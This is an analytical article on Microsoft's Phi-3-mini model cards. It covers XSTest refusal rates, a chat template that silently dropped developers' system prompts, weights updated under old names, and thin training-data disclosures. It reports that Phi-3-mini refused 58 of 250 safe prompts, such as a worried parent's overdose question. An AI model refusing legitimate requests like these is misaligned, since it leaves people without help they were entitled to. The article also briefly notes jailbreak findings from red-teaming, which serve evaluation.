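Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the unsafe prompts and 23.2% of the safe ones. Llama-3-8B refused 81.5% and 2.4%. In numbers of prompts:

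| | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 150 | 163 |
| Unsafe prompts not refused | 50 | 37 |
| Safe prompts refused | 58 | 6 |
| Safe prompts not refused | 192 | 244 |

Phi-3-mini made the wrong choice on 108 of the 450 prompts, answering 50 unsafe ones and refusing 58 safe ones. Llama-3-8B made the wrong choice on 43. All 58 refusals are failures, but some of the 50 answers may be harmless because the model can respond to an unsafe prompt by steering the conversation in a better direction. Fifty is therefore an upper limit on Phi-3-mini's harmful replies in this test.

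In the paper, Microsoft interprets the XSTest results as a trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The models at the extremes fit this pattern. Phi-2 refused almost no prompts of either kind, and Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe prompts and 26.4% of safe ones. But Phi-3-mini could have improved on both measures, because Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Phi-3-medium all refused more unsafe prompts and fewer safe ones than it did.

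The cards warn that the model might say something offensive, but they never mention over-refusal. Over-refusal could be a serious fault in the Spanish health app, because people who ask about overdoses, poisons or self-harm often need an answer. For example, the model might refuse to tell a worried parent how much paracetamol is too much.

### Figures for the limitations in the cards

The April cards warn about language and reliability only in general terms, but Microsoft's later benchmarks measure some of these limitations. The updated 128K model scored 56.4 on multilingual tests, almost the same as the 4K model and again the lowest of the six models compared. On factual knowledge, the two scored 35.8 and 38.4, also the lowest, while Llama-3-8B scored 43.1.

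The coding scores are less useful for assessing Microsoft's warning about other programming languages and less common Python packages. HumanEval and MBPP both test Python, so a score of 70 on MBPP is evidence about the area where Microsoft expected the model to do well.

The safety paper includes a bias score that would have been useful in the cards. The test changes only a sensitive detail in a prompt, such as a person's gender, and measures how consistent the answers remain. Phi-3-mini scored 0.825 out of 1, close to Mistral-7B's 0.827 and well below Gemma-7B's 0.950. Microsoft cautions that this group of tests mainly measures whether a model recognizes such problems, not what it writes on its own. The score also isn't broken down by group, so a developer using the model to screen job applications could see that it was less consistent than Gemma-7B, but not which applicants this would harm.

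## Corrections, later versions and reception

The most serious fault that developers found after the release was that system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation to steer the model, were not reaching it. Microsoft had caused this within ten days of the release by changing a file other than the card. The sample program in the April card includes a system prompt that asks the model to provide "safe, ethical and accurate information".

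### The missing system prompt

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template, a short piece of code that comes with the model, builds this text from a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system (the developer's instruction), the user or the assistant. Microsoft's new template had rules only for user and assistant messages. It left out system messages without producing an error, so the model answered as if the developer had given no instruction.

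Microsoft made the change between the release and 2 May 2024. An early example in the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library shows the system prompt in the text that the model received, so the first template worked. On 2 May, *phi3 chat_template does not support system role* (amitportnoy, 2024) deleted the prompt from that example. The list of file changes in Protect AI's *microsoft / Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* fits this date. It has an edit that "replaces system by user" shortly before a small correction to the tokenizer settings, and gugarosa made the same correction to the 128K model on 2 May in *fix(tokenizer_config): Adjusts `rstrip` of special tokens*.

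A user reported the problem in *New gguf chat template ignores the 'system' role when preparing chat completions*, a discussion about a compressed version of the model for ordinary computers. Microsoft staff replied that the model "has not been optimized for the system instruction" and gave better answers without one. They suggested adding the instruction to the user's first message. Orenguteng asked about the same problem in *Correct chat template, system?*, and an employee explained that Microsoft had decided late in training not to use the marker for system messages and had left it out of post-training. Another user in that discussion had already written a system prompt that made the model imitate GLaDOS, the sarcastic computer in the game *Portal*. A single reply is weak evidence, but the model could evidently follow such prompts at least some of the time.

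Microsoft's explanation is a fair reason to advise against system prompts, but not a fair reason to delete them silently. The template could have moved the instruction into the user's first message, as Microsoft was telling developers to do by hand. It could also have raised an error, as the template for Google's Gemma models did.

In *System prompts ignored in chat completions*, users asked Microsoft to have the template move the instruction automatically. One wanted any departure from normal behaviour to be "widely publicized on the model card". Another had programmed an application to look for "microsoft/Phi-3" and treat its prompts differently. A Microsoft employee promised to post a comparison of two ways to include the text. A maintainer of torchtune, a PyTorch library for fine-tuning models (training them further on new data), then said that torchtune kept the system prompt, as the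 original model had, while Hugging Face's training tool dropped it. People could therefore get different results from the same data through "silent errors". Torchtune's documentation page, *phi3_mini_tokenizer*, later included a warning that Microsoft ignored system messages.

Microsoft restored support for system prompts in the June 2024 update. The new card describes this as an improvement and does not mention that the template had been dropping system prompts. A user asked again for the promised comparison, but Microsoft staff did not post it in the discussion. Another user ran a small experiment and found that, on one dataset, fine-tuning went about equally well whether the instructions were in a system message or in the first user message. The experiment measured only how closely the model fitted its training examples, so it is weak evidence of how the placement affects answers to new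 questions, or the model without fine-tuning.

This matters for safety. Suppose the developer of the Spanish health app had written a system prompt telling the model to send anyone who mentions an overdose to the emergency services. The app passes its tests in April. In May, the developer rebuilds it with the latest files. The same code runs and the answers are just as fluent, but the rule about overdoses no longer reaches the model. The model would still refuse many dangerous requests because its safety training is intact, but that training does not include the developer's rule. The developer would discover the fault only by repeating the overdose tests or printing the text that the template produces. Even the April version offered less protection than it seemed to, because Microsoft had not trained the model to follow system prompts.

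The June 2024 update might not have fixed this app. For phones, Microsoft recommends a version of the model in the ONNX format, which has its own copy of the template. In *Missing system role prompt option in chat_template()*, abdelaziz found that this copy still had no rule for system messages after the main model had regained one.

### New weights under the old names

In the same update, *Update model* (gargamit, 2024) replaced the 128K model's weights on 1 July. A program that downloads Phi-3-mini by name now gets the new model. Anyone who wants the April version has to specify its commit id, a 40-character code that identifies one saved version of the files.

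Microsoft lists these gains in the updated 4K model card, *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*. Programs use the JSON and XML formats to exchange data, so a model that writes them correctly is easier to build into other software.

| Test | April weights | New weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing JSON | 11.5 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| Writing XML | 14.4 | 49.8 | 35.4 |
| Following instructions ("Challenge" set) | 24.6 | 42.3 | 17.7 |
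| GPQA | 23.7 | 30.6 | 6.9 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 70.9 | 2.1 |
| Following instructions ("Extra Hard" set) | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Following instructions ("Hard" set) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of the seven | 21.9 | 36.7 | 14.8 |

Nearly three quarters of the rise in the average comes from the JSON and XML tests. Microsoft does not explain in the card how it scored them. If 52.3 is the percentage of correct JSON outputs, the updated model still failed almost half the time, and developers would need to check its output before passing it to another program. Microsoft's claim that reasoning improved significantly has less support, because MMLU rose by only two points and GPQA rose from about the level of random guessing to about six points above it.

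The updated card is inconsistent about how Microsoft made the new weights. The release notes mention only additional post-training data, but the training section now gives 4.9 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion, ten days of training instead of seven, and training dates in May and June 2024 instead of February to April. Post-training usually takes a tiny fraction of the extra 1.6 trillion tokens, so it can hardly account for the increase. Training time grew by about 43% and data by about 48%, which suggests that Microsoft either extended the main training run or did a new one. For developers who tested the April model, that much extra training could change its behaviour in ways the release notes do not mention.

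Microsoft left the wording of "Responsible AI Considerations" unchanged. It sensibly encouraged users to test the new release in their own applications, but did not indicate whether the model now refused more or fewer harmful requests.

The cards still had no version number, so users had to find their own way to tell the two models apart. BernardH, in *Update for the june 2024 update of the Phi 3 model?*, wrote that people sometimes called the new model "3.1", and asked the maker of a model based on Phi-3-mini to switch to it. ManniX-ITA, in *Update Phi-3 mini to June 2024 release?*, made the same request for another derived model. Both considered the new weights much better, which supports Microsoft's general claim of improvement. A model described as based on Phi-3-mini could use either version.

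### The data summary of December 2025

The 4K model's card now links to a data summary that Microsoft dated 10 December 2025. This single summary covers six Phi-3 models and two converted versions of the 4K model. It gives the size of the training data as a range of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is much less useful than the figure of 4.9 trillion already on the card.

The summary gives 21 May 2024 as the release date for everything it covers. Microsoft released the larger Phi-3 models that day, but it had released the original Phi-3-mini about a month earlier and released the new weights later. Microsoft also says it first used the dataset for training in October 2023, although the April cards date the training to February to April 2024. The data end in October 2023, so someone may have entered the same date twice.

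When asked whether it used personal data to train the models, Microsoft answers that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. It gives similar answers about copyrighted material and information on groups of consumers, so a reader cannot tell whether the data contain any of these. It says more clearly that it used public datasets and synthetic data, cleaned or modified the data before training, and did not obtain unlicensed private datasets from other parties. The answer about private datasets adds to what the card says, but Microsoft does not name any of the public datasets.

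California's AB 2013, one of two laws that call for documents of this kind, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin's guide *California's AB 2013* (2025), this includes copyright status, personal and consumer information, cleaning, synthetic data and the dates of first use. Microsoft's form has questions about all of these but does not mention the law, and the overlap alone does not establish that Microsoft wrote its summary for California. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the law in the titles of their disclosures, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

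The evidence for a link to the European Union's AI Act is stronger. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training data and comes with a template. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4, a later and larger model, is very similar to its summary for Phi-3. European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* (2026) describes the Phi-4 summary as following the EU template. AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that the summary's structure closely matched the template, although the numbering and questions differed and some sections were missing. Microsoft probably adapted the same template for Phi-3, but the Phi-3 summary does not mention the EU either.

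The Dublin group gave the Phi-4 summary a D for transparency (33.3%) and an F for usefulness (24.5%), the lowest score among the summaries it had assessed in its initial research. It objected that Microsoft named no large public datasets, left out the section on data collected from websites, and answered the question about personal data with an irrelevant and unclear statement. The Phi-3 summary has the same faults, so it would probably get similar grades.

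### Outside ratings

The best-known transparency rating from the time of the release covers Phi-2, not Phi-3. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on 100 points of disclosure in May 2024. The average was 58 and the highest score 85. Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024), the company's entry in the index, gave Phi-2 four of the ten points for describing the training data and none for disclosing copyright status, licences or personal information. Microsoft avoided the same subjects in the Phi-3 data summary a year and a half later.

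Phi-2 earned one of its four points for naming its data sources. Its card named two public collections of web text, Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, and identified GPT-3.5 as the model that wrote the synthetic data. The Phi-3-mini cards name no dataset and no model that wrote the synthetic text. Under Stanford's rules, a general phrase such as "sourced from the Internet" does not earn the point, so Phi-3-mini would probably not have earned it.

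The European Open Source AI Index rates Microsoft's model cards more favorably. According to its Phi entry, which covers Phi-4, the card provides the required information, but its claims about training data are very generic. Such ratings mainly measure disclosure, so a card can score well even if some of its statements are wrong. For Phi-3-mini, the Hugging Face discussions are more revealing, because developers there reported faults they had found while using the model.

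### The Phi-4-mini card and present use

In February 2025, Microsoft released Phi-4-mini-instruct, which also has 3.8 billion parameters, with a fuller card. The card lists 23 supported languages and includes the warnings about multilingual safety and long conversations that had previously appeared in the safety paper. In its "Safety Evaluation and Red-Teaming" section, Microsoft reports that its red team tested the model in eight languages, including Spanish, for four kinds of harm, one of which was specialized advice. The model resisted jailbreaks across languages, but attacks that drew on a particular language and culture could still produce harmful content, and longer conversations might also weaken its resistance. These findings would have helped the developer of the Spanish health app, although Microsoft gives no failure rates.

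An appendix on benchmarks may help explain Llama-3-8B's odd HumanEval score in the April Phi-3 tables. Microsoft writes that some models score badly because they ignore the required format, for example by putting a polite sentence before their code, and that its testers may then try a different system prompt. Microsoft also describes how it searched the Phi-4-mini training data for text that matched benchmark questions and removed it. The Phi-3-mini cards do not describe such a process.

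Problems with Microsoft's chat templates continued in Phi-4. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Daniel and Michael Han found a small bug in the model's template and another in its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

Microsoft retired both Phi-3-mini models from Azure on 30 August 2025 and recommends Phi-4-mini-instruct as the replacement. In June 2026, Azure's catalog still displayed the 4K model's card, including the section on content filtering, although customers could no longer use the model there. The 4K model can still be downloaded from Hugging Face, where its page in September 2026 showed 475,938 downloads over the previous month. The number of users is probably much smaller, because automated systems can download the same files repeatedly. Still, the card has readers more than two years after the release.
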